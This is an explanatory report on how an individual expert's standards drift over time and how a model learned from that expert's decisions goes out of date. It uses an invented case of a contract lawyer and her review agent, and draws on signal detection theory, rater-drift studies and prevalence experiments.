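# Drift in an individual expert's standards and keeping a learned model of them current

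## What it means for an expert's standards to change and for a model of them to go out of date

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. It can learn to do part of a professional's work the way that professional would. A developer uses the record of what the expert accepted, rejected and rewrote to build a *learned model*, a stored representation of the expert's standards that predicts or imitates their judgments. Meanwhile, the expert keeps changing as new rules arrive, habits form and workloads rise. *Drift* is a lasting change in what the expert requires, whether for better or worse, sudden or slow. If nobody updates the learned model after drift, it keeps predicting the judgments the expert would have made before the change.

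### A lawyer and her agent

In an invented case, a company lawyer reviews suppliers' contracts, especially the liability clause, which limits how much one side can claim from the other when something goes wrong. She either signs the clause off or sends it back. After she has reviewed about a thousand clauses over a year, the company gives her an agent that has learned from her decisions and now does the first review. It recommends sign-off or return and drafts the note to the supplier. When she disagrees, she makes a *correction*, which is an edit, a rejection or an instruction that changes what the agent produced.

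Then her standards change twice. A court rules that a general cap on liability also covers losses from leaked customer data, and from that day she demands an exception for data breaches. Some months later, the year-end rush begins and she stops checking notice periods, the number of days the company has to report a claim before it loses the right to make one. She would defend the first change to anybody, but she has hardly noticed the second. The second change is erosion if she would not defend it once someone showed her the facts.

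In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) describe a system similar to her agent. They worked with a utility company to predict whether a revised contract provision was acceptable. They had few expert labels, so they inferred labels from old negotiations. A provision that someone later edited counted as unacceptable, and one that differed from the template but stayed unedited counted as acceptable. Their best classifier was right on 84.7% of 430 real revisions, where answering "acceptable" every time would have scored 67%. The labels came from a company's negotiations rather than one lawyer's, but a single lawyer's edits are also evidence of her standards.

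### A standard as features, weights and a threshold

A *standard* is what one expert requires of a piece of work: the features that count, how much each counts, and where the line for acceptance lies. For the lawyer, let three features take the value 1 when a clause has the property and 0 when it does not:

- x₁: the cap is lower than the contract's annual value
- x₂: there is no exception for data breaches
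- x₃: the notice period is under 30 days

Her standard is then a small logistic model:

P(send back) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − θ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights w set how much each feature counts, and the *threshold* θ is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects a clause. Suppose in her first year the weights are 3, 0 and 3 and the threshold is 2. The ruling raises w₂ from 0 to 4, and the rush lowers w₃ from 3 to 0.

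| Clause | First year | After the ruling | Busy season |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three properties | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Cap too low, nothing else | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| No data-breach exception, nothing else | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Short notice period, nothing else | 73% | 73% | 12% |

Each percentage is the probability that she sends the clause back. The 12% in the top row reflects slips and reasons outside the three features. θ stays the same in both changes. If she had become more lenient overall, θ would have risen and the percentage in every row would have fallen.

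Psychologists have long fitted models of this kind to people. In a method called policy capturing, they show someone many cases whose features vary, record the verdicts, and estimate how much weight the person gives each feature. *Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2013) notes in reviewing this research that a regression model of an expert's judgments usually predicts that expert's future judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes people's insight into their own weights as real but partial, so asking the lawyer for her standard and fitting it from her decisions can give two different answers.

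Some evidence supports separating noticing a feature from caring about it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how judges choose the better of two AI responses. Most of the judges were language models, but seven people also rated 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. The people agreed with one another on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes, such as which response was more specific, 92.8% of the time. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the result fits the idea that two reviewers, or one reviewer in two different years, can see the same clause in the same way and still reach different verdicts. The paper also cautions that fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour and not necessarily the internal process behind it, which applies to the lawyer too.

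### Three forms of learned model

Fitted weights are the simplest form. Topollai and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, but its features are embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Nobody can read these numbers the way a lawyer can read a feature such as "cap too low".

A second form is a language model that a developer has tuned on the expert's preferences. When the lawyer rewrites the agent's note, her version a and the agent's version a′ make a pair in which she prefers a. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that

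P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(a) − r(a′))

where r is a hidden score for quality. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, skips the separate estimate of r. It puts in its place τ·log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π is the probability that the tuned model gives to the text, π₀ the probability before tuning, and τ a constant that controls how far the model may move. Training raises the probability of the versions she preferred relative to those she rejected. Her standard ends up spread over billions of parameters, with no w₂ that anyone could look up.

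The third form is written rules and memories. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) turned 95 guidelines from a company's playbook for non-disclosure agreements into explicit logical rules. A language model answers narrow true-or-false questions about the contract, and a rule engine derives the verdict from the answers. They compared it only with methods that need no labelled examples, arguing that company playbooks change too often for anyone to label examples for each policy. *TellOnce* (2026) uses written rules for individual users, storing each correction of a coding agent as a rule with a stated scope that later feedback can revise.

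Right after an expert's standards change, only a few corrections reflect the change, so a method has to work well with little data. Cao and colleagues fitted language-model judges to new target labels by refitting weights on six attributes, by fine-tuning, and with a written rubric that used the same attributes. With 256 labels from each data source, refitting the weights beat fine-tuning on all four models they tried; with the full training data, fine-tuning won on three of the four. Refitted weights also beat the rubric on three of the four models and came within a tenth of a point on the other. The targets were public datasets and not a person, so this is only a hint that small models, such as a set of weights, are the better choice in the weeks after a ruling.

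### Discrimination and threshold

A falling rejection rate can mean that the lawyer wants more evidence before she objects, or that she has become worse at spotting faults. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studies of perception, separates the two. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of faulty clauses that she sends back, and F, the false-alarm rate, the share of sound clauses that she sends back anyway. Let z(p) convert a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then, in the form that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give:

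d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

*Discrimination*, d′, measures how well she tells good work from bad, regardless of where she sets her threshold. The threshold, c, is measured by its distance from the neutral point. It corresponds to θ on another scale, and a positive value means she leans towards signing off. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so that a positive value means she leans against it.

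Suppose she starts with H = 90% and F = 10%, so d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. Later H is 78%. If F has dropped to 4%, d′ is 2.52 and c is 0.49, so she can tell good work from bad about as well as before but objects less readily. If F has risen to 22%, d′ is 1.54 and c is still 0, so she has become worse at telling good work from bad. H is the same in both cases, so we also need F to know which change occurred. Quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold, and that remedies aimed at failing discrimination would not work.

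The measures assume that the evidence for faulty and for sound items follows two normal curves of equal spread. Yes-or-no verdicts alone are not enough to test this assumption. With one expert and few cases, a rate of exactly 0 or 1 is also likely, which makes z infinite. The most common remedy is to replace 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases.

A harder problem is that somebody has to decide which clauses are faulty, and that decision can also go out of date. In the lawyer's first year, with low caps and short notice periods as the faults, the logistic model gives d′ = 1.80. If a short notice period is the only fault in half the faulty clauses, her busy-season shortcut alone lowers d′ to 0.99. The ruling alone lowers it to 0.62 if she is scored against an answer key from before the ruling and half of the clauses that key marks as sound lack the data-breach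 exception. By the old key, her response to the court looks like a worse loss of skill than skipping a check.

### The same case judged differently, or different cases

*Concept drift* is change over time in the data that a model has to predict. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish real drift, a change in P(y|X), from virtual drift, a change in P(X), where X is the features of a case and y is the verdict given on it. The two can happen together. In this report, "drift" means only real drift, and virtual drift is called a change in *case mix*, the kinds of cases the expert sees and how common each kind is.

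Suppose that in the lawyer's first year 10% of clauses have a low cap and the rest have nothing wrong. She sends back 18% of the clauses she reviews. The company then takes on tougher suppliers, and low caps rise to 30% of clauses. She now sends back 30%, even though she would judge any given clause the same way as before.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) treats the distinction as inessential from a practical point of view. That is defensible if the only aim is to predict the next label, because a model may need refitting in either case. But the distinction matters if the aim is to follow one person's standard, because the tougher suppliers are no reason to rewrite hers.

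### How change unfolds

The court ruling causes a *sudden* change in the expert's standard, from one day to the next. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the time between its start and its end, and a sudden drift has a width of zero.

In *gradual* change, the old and new standards coexist for a while before the new one replaces the old one. If there had been no ruling, only talk among colleagues, the lawyer might have demanded the exception in one contract out of ten, then in half, then in nearly all. The first few demands would have looked like slips, and Žliobaitė warns that the beginning of a gradual drift is easily confused with random noise. In *incremental* change, a single standard moves in small steps. For example, the lawyer might want a cap of 100% of annual value, then 105%, then 110%.

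In *recurring* change, an old standard returns. Žliobaitė's example is a newspaper reader who looks up racing drivers' biographies in the days after a race, with no fixed schedule. If the lawyer stops considering notice periods every December and starts again in January, her change is recurring.

It may also be *context-bound*, meaning that the cause is a circumstance, here her workload, and the standard shifts whenever that circumstance does. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2014), in *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations*, found something similar in a simulated emergency room. Ninety-seven nurses judged whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration, with a limit of 20 seconds on 12 of the 25 cases. In logistic models of their answers, the relative weight on heart rate was 0.298 without the limit and 0.098 with it, while the share of correct judgments did not change significantly.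 The timed and untimed cases were different patients, which may explain part of the gap, and the models pool all the nurses, two thirds of them students. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that dropping a check always reduces accuracy.

A context-bound standard is not drift if the model includes the context. If u is 1 in the rush and 0 otherwise, replacing w₃ with 3(1 − u) gives a formula that covers both seasons without changing over time. The change in her standard becomes drift if January comes and she never goes back to reading notice periods. In December, neither she nor the agent's developer can be sure whether she will.

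### The assumption of fixed preferences

Most methods for learning from people ignore changes in their standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing techniques model a person's preferences as one static reward function, a fixed rule for scoring outcomes. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, find the same assumption in research that infers how doctors decide, even though clinical practice keeps evolving. The assumption is attractive because, if the standard never changes, every past decision is evidence about the same thing and more data always helps.

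Inferring an expert's standards can go badly wrong if the method assumes they are fixed when they are changing. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a demonstrator who was still learning a task and tried to infer which of 25 possible goals it had. Even after 181 demonstrations, a method that treated the demonstrator as unchanging gave the true goal a probability barely above the 4% of a blind guess. Giles and Chan allow that a true expert might not change while giving demonstrations. That is reasonable over one session but much less so over a year of contracts, and individual experts' standards do change.

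For the lawyer, the cost is easy to work out. Suppose that no clause has more than one of the three properties, and that her record from before the ruling holds 300 clauses that lacked only the data-breach exception. Another 25 of these arrive each month. She sent back 12% of the old ones and sends back 88% of the new. A logistic model that gives every decision equal weight will reproduce the overall share, which four months after the ruling is

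(300 × 0.12 + 100 × 0.88)/400 = 0.31

This corresponds to a weight w₂ of about 1.2, but her actual weight was 0 before the ruling and has been 4 since. At 31% the agent still recommends signing off every such clause. The recommendation changes only when the new cases outnumber the old, which takes a full year of her correcting the same mistake, and would take three years if she had three years of history.

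Preference-tuned language models have the same problem, because the standard training objective sums over all pairs regardless of their dates. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods treat outdated data the same as fresh data, and treat real changes of preference as label noise. Written memories don't average over the pairs, but they depend on which part of the history reaches the model that writes them. In one of its two tests, *HabitusMem* (2026), which rewrites a user's preferences from the interaction log, keeps only the beginning of any log that is too long to fit. Truncating a log this way could leave out the ruling altogether.

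Discarding everything old would solve the lawyer's first problem but create another. Carroll and colleagues ask whether an AI system should serve a person's past, present or future preferences. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later orders fast food. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that fitting a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences risks misrepresenting their longer-term commitments. After the ruling, the lawyer plainly wants the agent to follow her current standard. In December it is less clear that she does, because an agent that copies her last fifty decisions will stop checking notice periods at the one time of year when she has no time to check them herself.

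## Evidence that individual experts' standards move, and what moves them

The most direct test of whether an expert's standard has changed is to have the expert judge the same cases again years later, without seeing the first verdicts. Because the cases are the same, a change in case mix cannot explain a difference in the verdicts. Such tests are rare, and most of the evidence on individual drift comes from examination marking, data labelling and experiments on perception. These studies usually cover hours or weeks instead of years, but they provide more evidence about causes.

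### Two pathologists regrade their own slides

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by examining tissue under a microscope and giving it a Gleason score. A higher score means a more dangerous cancer, and 6 or below counts as low risk. In a study that Smith and colleagues published in 2002, two specialists regraded 38 specimens that they had first graded in 1989–1991. They did the second reading in 2000 and did not see their original grades. Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, give the results in a review of how prostate grading has changed:

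| Specimens | Number | Upgraded | Downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 23 | 8 (35%) | 2 (9%) |
| Surgically removed prostates | 15 | 2 (13%) | 0 (0%) |
| Both | 38 | 10 (26%) | 2 (5%) |

A change here means a move between three bands: 6 or below, 7, and 8 or above.

The sample has only 23 biopsies, so the 95% confidence interval for the share upgraded is wide, from about 19% to 55%. The counts also pool the two pathologists, so one of them may have changed much more than the other.

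The ten upgrades and two downgrades are weaker evidence of stricter grading than they seem, because 25 of the 38 specimens started in the lowest band and could only go up. Two pathologists with stable standards who made random slips would also have upgraded more specimens than they downgraded. Of the 13 specimens that could go down, two (15%) did, compared with at least 26% of those that could go up. That difference still leans towards stricter grading, but not by much. The counts also don't show how many grades would have changed if the pathologists had reread the slides after a month, too soon for much drift.

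Semsarian and colleagues attribute the general rise in prostate grades to explicit changes in the rules and unspoken changes in pathologists' thresholds. They date the main expansions of the higher-grade criteria to conferences in 2005 and 2014. Both conferences came after the second reading, so if these two pathologists did become stricter, the conferences did not cause it. In the other three studies in the review, a different pathologist did the second reading, so those studies are evidence about the profession rather than about an individual.

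### Drift among examination markers

Examination boards have far more data on individuals, because their markers score many scripts in a short time and the boards keep the scores. Researchers define a marker's *severity* as how low the marker scores work of a given quality. Severity corresponds to the threshold. Researchers call a change in severity, or in any other part of a marker's behaviour, *rater drift*.

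*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews earlier studies in which raters' severity shifted over a month and even from one marking day to the next. In one of these studies, of ratings of dramatic performances, severity changed regardless of the raters' expertise.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of a group of essay markers in five successive periods. The markers drifted towards the mean, which suggests that harsh ones eased and lenient ones tightened. Contact with colleagues could produce this pattern, but so could chance. The marker who looks harshest in the first period probably looks that way partly because of the scripts they happened to receive, and would then look less harsh later even if their standards stayed the same. Hoskens and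 Wilson also tried to test whether prompt feedback reduces drift, by giving information on severity to the markers' group leaders, who passed it on. The comparison with a control condition failed, they believed, because of contamination at the level of the leaders.

When only one person marks each essay, a low score can mean a harsh marker or a weak essay. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) addressed this problem in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* by using benchmark essays, whose scores a panel of very experienced markers had agreed on. The researchers handed out copies during live marking, so every marker scored some of the same essays and the researchers could compare those scores with the panel's.

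Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used data from the 2002 round of the same American examination and found that some markers' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on. Others changed in how they used the categories of the scale, such as by giving a particular score more or less often. In terms of signal detection theory, the change in accuracy is closer to a change in discrimination, and the change in category use is closer to a change in threshold, although a scale with several grades has several thresholds.

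Over longer periods, an expert's past standards become a poor guide to their current ones. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows a large group of markers on the writing paper of a national examination from 2002 to 2014, using one measure of severity and two of consistency. Individual markers' severity and consistency were not stable, and were hard, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. The group as a whole became more stable when the same markers returned, and less stable when few returned and many newcomers joined.

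This result may mean that markers hold their standards partly in common, and that an individual's standards shift when the group breaks up. It could also come from how severity is measured. Severity is often measured relative to the other markers, and in that case a marker who has not changed will look more lenient if the newcomers are harsh. Comparing the lawyer from the first section with her department would create the same problem, because the arrival of strict new colleagues would make her look as if she had relaxed her standards.

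### Why examination results hardly move

Candidates' results often change much less than markers' standards do. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises an analysis in which three of the testing company's researchers compared markers' scores with expert scores for the same answers, across three rounds of a multi-state school test between 2016 and 2018. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, and the marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay marking became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. In total, the drift changed students' scores by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

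*DRIFT happens, sometimes* reports even less drift in a clinical examination. It found significant drift in one of 228 sets of examiner scores, where the examiner had become progressively harsher. This drift affected the outcome of one candidate, who was close to the pass mark at every other station. The examiners' training may have helped to limit drift.

Individual drifts cancelling out probably explains part of the school test result. If n markers shift independently, each by an amount with standard deviation s, their average shifts by only about s/√n. If a hundred markers each drift by half a grade, some up and some down, their average moves by about a twentieth of a grade. An agent that learns from one expert has n = 1, so that expert's drift is not averaged out.

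Park's simulations suggest another reason. They used a statistical model that estimates each marker's thresholds and discrimination, then sorts the essays into grades. Changes in severity barely affected how accurately the model sorted essays, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect. This makes sense, because a model can adjust for harshness it has detected, but if a marker can no longer tell a good essay from a mediocre one, the scores lack the information needed to correct them.

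The clinical result differs because most individual examiners' standards held steady, leaving little drift to cancel. It covers a single examination, with trained examiners and presumably an agreed scoring scheme. A lawyer working alone for a year has less to keep her standards steady. Still, one case in 228 is a good reason not to assume drift whenever an expert makes a few unusual corrections in an afternoon.

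### How judging changes the judge

People learn from the cases they judge, even when nobody tells them whether they were right. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Five psychologists and five communication specialists counted as experts, and the other 15 people were teenagers, parents and teachers. For each dialogue, they chose from a list of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and used their own words to describe the influencer's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the possible consequences.

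Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, another 174 or 175 over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The averages per dialogue for the repeated texts were:

| Items noted | Experts, before | Experts, after | Non-experts, before | Non-experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 2.06 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Reactions | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Intentions | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
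| Consequences | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |

The experts showed statistically significant increases in the reactions, intentions and consequences they noticed, while the non-experts showed no significant increase. Based on their interviews, Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that prior familiarity with the field helped people learn faster.

The experts changed more than the non-experts in their written observations, but less in their choice of techniques. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with their own earlier technique choices at 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the non-experts. An agent that learned only from the experts' technique labels would have missed the larger change, which was in their written observations.

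The annotators assigned almost the same number of technique labels in the first round (1,821) as in the last (1,816), but they changed many individual labels. On average, they kept only 65% of the labels for each technique. They kept 74.5% for flattery and 40.8% for "liking", a vaguer category. Annotators replaced "liking" with "labeling" fifteen times, and the use of "labeling" rose by 46.4% overall. Swaps like these look more like people learning to tell similar techniques apart than like random slips, which would not be expected to favour one direction.

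Other explanations remain. Nobody relabelled the 30 dialogues without doing the main task in between, so we can't tell how much the labels would have changed anyway. The researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, which could have changed how people understood the task, although they avoided using any of the dialogues as examples. The annotators' self-ratings were mixed. Their confidence in their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, but they rated the work as more demanding and their own performance as worse.

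Markiewicz and colleagues then tested whether the change affected a model. They trained models on either the early or the late labels of the repeated dialogues and tested them on the main set. They scored the models by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators named, divided by the number that either named.

With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 on the early labels and 0.536 on the late ones. The gap shrank to 0.009 with ten examples and 0.001 with three. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned, scored 0.268 on the early labels and 0.275 on the late ones. These small gains came from labels that at least three of the five annotators agreed on. When only two had to agree, the difference was insignificant.

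Markiewicz and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the late labels were better. But the same people labelled the test set, also after the question-and-answer session, so the late labels may have helped only because they came from a standard closer to the one behind the test. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the annotators had improved. Either way, recent labels were slightly more useful than an equal number of old ones for an agent that has to predict an expert's current judgments.

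Judging can also change which features a person looks for. The tool EvalGen helps software developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best agree with those marks. Its makers watched nine people use it, mostly on the task of picking out names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They found that grading changed the participants' criteria, and named this *criteria drift*.

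The drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. In the lawyer's logistic model, adding a criterion raises a weight from zero, as the court ruling did for data breaches. Relaxing "all" to "most" means that a fault must be more serious before the same feature counts.

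The sessions lasted between 45 and 75 minutes, and the participants were forming a standard for an unfamiliar task rather than revising one they had held for years. The speed of the change therefore probably doesn't carry over to an established expert, but the mechanism might. A lawyer who has only reviewed clauses written by people has no settled view on the mistakes peculiar to a language model, and she will have to form one as she meets them.

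One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This is a problem for models learned from a person's decisions. If the person feels bound by precedent, their decisions can lag behind their standard, so the record can look stable after the standard has moved.

### When faults become rare

A change in case mix can cause an expert's standard to drift, because people's thresholds respond to how often they meet a fault. The example in the first section left out this effect by keeping the lawyer's standard fixed while tougher suppliers raised the share of clauses with a low cap. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the fault, or whatever else the person is looking for. Psychologists have found two opposite responses to a fall in prevalence.

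In *prevalence-induced concept change*, people start to count more borderline cases as instances of something when it becomes rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated this in seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had not called blue before. The students who kept seeing the original mix did not change.

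The effect still appeared when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they told people to be consistent, and when they offered people money for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

In the study closest to professional review, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The participants were not experienced ethics reviewers and had no written rules or past cases to refer to.

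A common explanation is that people judge a case partly by how it compares with others they have seen recently. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe one version, range-frequency theory. It can be written as

J = wR + (1 − w)F

where J is how bad a case seems, R is its position between the mildest and the worst case seen, F is the share of recent cases that are milder, and w is the weight on position. Take a clause exactly halfway between the best and the worst, with w = 0.5. If half of the recent clauses were milder, J = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If the suppliers improve and 80% are now milder, J = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The clause has not changed, and if the lawyer's cutoff is 0.6, she now sends it back.

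Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They cite experiments on body size in which it appeared in judgments of women but not of men, which a purely statistical mechanism would not predict. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence of cases whose mix changed partway through. It developed the opposite bias, recognising 61% of the rare cases and nearly all of the common ones on a test set where one category was rare. The labels came from a fixed rule, so the network could not have learned a human shift from them. Still, the result suggests that the same change in case mix can shift a learned model and the person it copies in opposite directions.

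The opposite response is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people report something less readily when it is rare and miss a larger share of it. Researchers have found it in radiologists looking for cancer and in airport staff looking for weapons in luggage.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference in which way people's standards shift. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review experiments in which people who were told after each case whether they were right showed the low-prevalence effect. People who had no feedback and didn't know the prevalence often shifted the other way, at least when the category had no clear boundary, such as which dots count as blue. However, people who already know that something is rare can show the low-prevalence effect without feedback.

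Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback try to balance their two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Suppose the lawyer catches 75% of faulty clauses and wrongly returns 25% of sound ones. If half of all clauses are faulty, she makes equal numbers of each error. If the share falls to 20%, then in every 100 clauses she misses 5 faults and wrongly returns 20 sound clauses. She learns from feedback that four out of five of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes more reluctant to object.

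If her discrimination stays the same, she has to move c from 0 to about 0.54 to balance the errors again. Her hit rate then drops to 55% and her false-alarm rate to 11%, which gives about 9 errors of each kind. Her total falls from 25 errors to 18, so her accuracy improves, but she now misses 9 of the 20 faulty clauses instead of 5. A missed fault may cost the company far more than a needless return.

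### The blast-cell experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested 21 experts, mostly medical technologists, and 25 novices who had completed a short training. Participants saw images of single cells for two seconds each and decided whether each was a blast cell, an abnormal white blood cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Three specialists had classified the images beforehand.

Each participant did two blocks of 360 trials in random order, one with feedback after each answer and one without. In both blocks, half of the first 120 cells were blasts, and 20% of the remaining 240 were. Nobody told the participants the share of blasts or that it would change.

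The average thresholds below follow from the coefficients of the linear model that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the results. A higher c means more reluctance to call a cell a blast.

| Group | Feedback | c at 50% blasts | c at 20% blasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Yes | −0.04 | 0.55 | +0.59 |
| Experts | Yes | 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.26 |
| Novices | No | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Experts | No | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

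With feedback, both groups became significantly more reluctant, but the experts shifted less than half as much as the novices. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. The small negative changes are in the direction Levari and colleagues found but could easily be due to chance.

The experts got 79.7% correct, against 67.7% for the non-experts. Discrimination mostly stayed level when the prevalence changed, so the shift was in threshold rather than skill. Among the experts, both those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year and those who reviewed fewer than 500 shifted significantly, but with nine people in each group, only a large difference between the groups would have been detectable.

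The same shift in threshold may have different causes. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on blast cells in which Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence directly. This mainly made novices lean towards one answer before looking at the cell, while it changed how experts weighed the evidence in the image. An expert whose threshold has moved in this way may feel that the cells look different, so asking them whether they have become more lenient would not reveal much.

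The order of the blocks also mattered, because a temporary change in case mix moved the novices' threshold and it did not return without feedback. Novices who began without feedback had a nearly neutral threshold of 0.04 when half the cells were blasts. Others started the block without feedback just after finishing the one with feedback, which had ended with blasts at 20%. Half the cells were blasts again, but their threshold was 0.83 over the first 60 trials and 0.91 over the last 60.

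The carry-over is harder to see in the experts. Their threshold in the same condition was 0.55 after a block with feedback and 0.37 without one. The two groups had only 12 and 9 people. Even the experts who began without feedback leaned clearly towards "not a blast" from the start. Lyu and colleagues think this may reflect years of work in which blasts were rare, although they did not know how common blasts were in the experts' laboratories.

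Experts may not need feedback on each case to adjust their threshold. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) gave medical practitioners sets of 50 hip X-rays without feedback, with fractures in either 80% or 20% of them. When fractures were rare, specialists who regularly diagnose them became more reluctant to report one (average c rose from −0.07 to 0.05), while other doctors and medical students became more willing (average c fell from 0.00 to −0.11). The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's change was significant on its own. If the pattern is real, the specialists may have adjusted because they brought expectations from their daily work.

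None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over a year, and most gave either complete feedback or none. The lawyer's feedback is lopsided, because a supplier whose sound clause she returned will complain the same day, while a fault she missed comes to light only if something goes wrong, perhaps years later. If people do balance the errors they hear about, her threshold would rise gradually even with a constant case mix. An agent that screens her clauses would also change the mix, because it decides which ones she still looks at closely.

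## Separating a changed standard from inconsistency and from a changed mix of cases

If the lawyer sends back a clause that she signed a year ago, her standard may still be the same. People judge the same case differently for passing reasons, such as tiredness or which detail they noticed first. This *inconsistency* makes some judgments stricter and others more lenient, while drift is a lasting shift in one direction.

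The logistic model from the first section implies that she would often be inconsistent even with a fixed standard. She returns a clause whose only fault is a low cap 73% of the time. If her readings are independent, two readings of that clause disagree with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39%. She returns a clause with nothing wrong 12% of the time, so two readings of it disagree with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21%. In her first year, one clause in ten had a low cap and the rest had nothing wrong. With that mix, she would change about 9 out of 40 verdicts on a second reading.

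How often experts repeat their own judgements varies widely with the task. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, raters graded the same written answers twice, and individual raters gave the same grade both times for 48% to 76% of the answers. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports 99.3% to 100% agreement among its author's grammatical analyses of repeated passages in medieval Latin documents, where the same formulas recur weeks or months apart. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because staying consistent is easiest where the text repeats. Contracts also contain a lot of standard wording, so the lawyer's record probably already includes some repeats.

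### McNemar's test

A *hidden repeat* is an old case that the expert judges again without being told it is old. Suppose the agent's developer picks 40 of the lawyer's first-year clauses at random and slips them into her current work. She changes 9 verdicts, 8 from sign to return and 1 from return to sign. The model predicts about 9 changes for a fixed standard, so the number of changes is no evidence of drift, but the imbalance in their direction is.

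McNemar's exact test sets aside the 31 unchanged verdicts and treats each change as a coin toss, because inconsistency alone should produce as many changes one way as the other. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1:

p = 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039

There are 9 ways to get eight heads in nine tosses and 1 way to get nine heads, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally lopsided splits in the other direction. A result this lopsided would be unusual if her standard had not changed.

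A 5-to-4 split would be no evidence of drift (p = 1, because nine changes cannot divide more evenly), but it would not prove that her standard was fixed. The court ruling changes some decisions from signing to returning, and the year-end rush changes others from returning to signing, so the two effects could cancel out. The developer can look for this by testing clauses without a data-breach exception separately from clauses with a short notice period, but the counts soon become too small. Five changes, all in the same direction, give p = 0.06, and at least six are needed to get below 0.05. Even if each change had a four-in-five chance of being towards returning, a test with nine changes would detect the drift only 44% of the time.

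A third reading a few months later helps show whether a change lasts. If the 8 new returns came from the ruling, she would return about 7 of them again, but only about 2 if they came from inconsistency.

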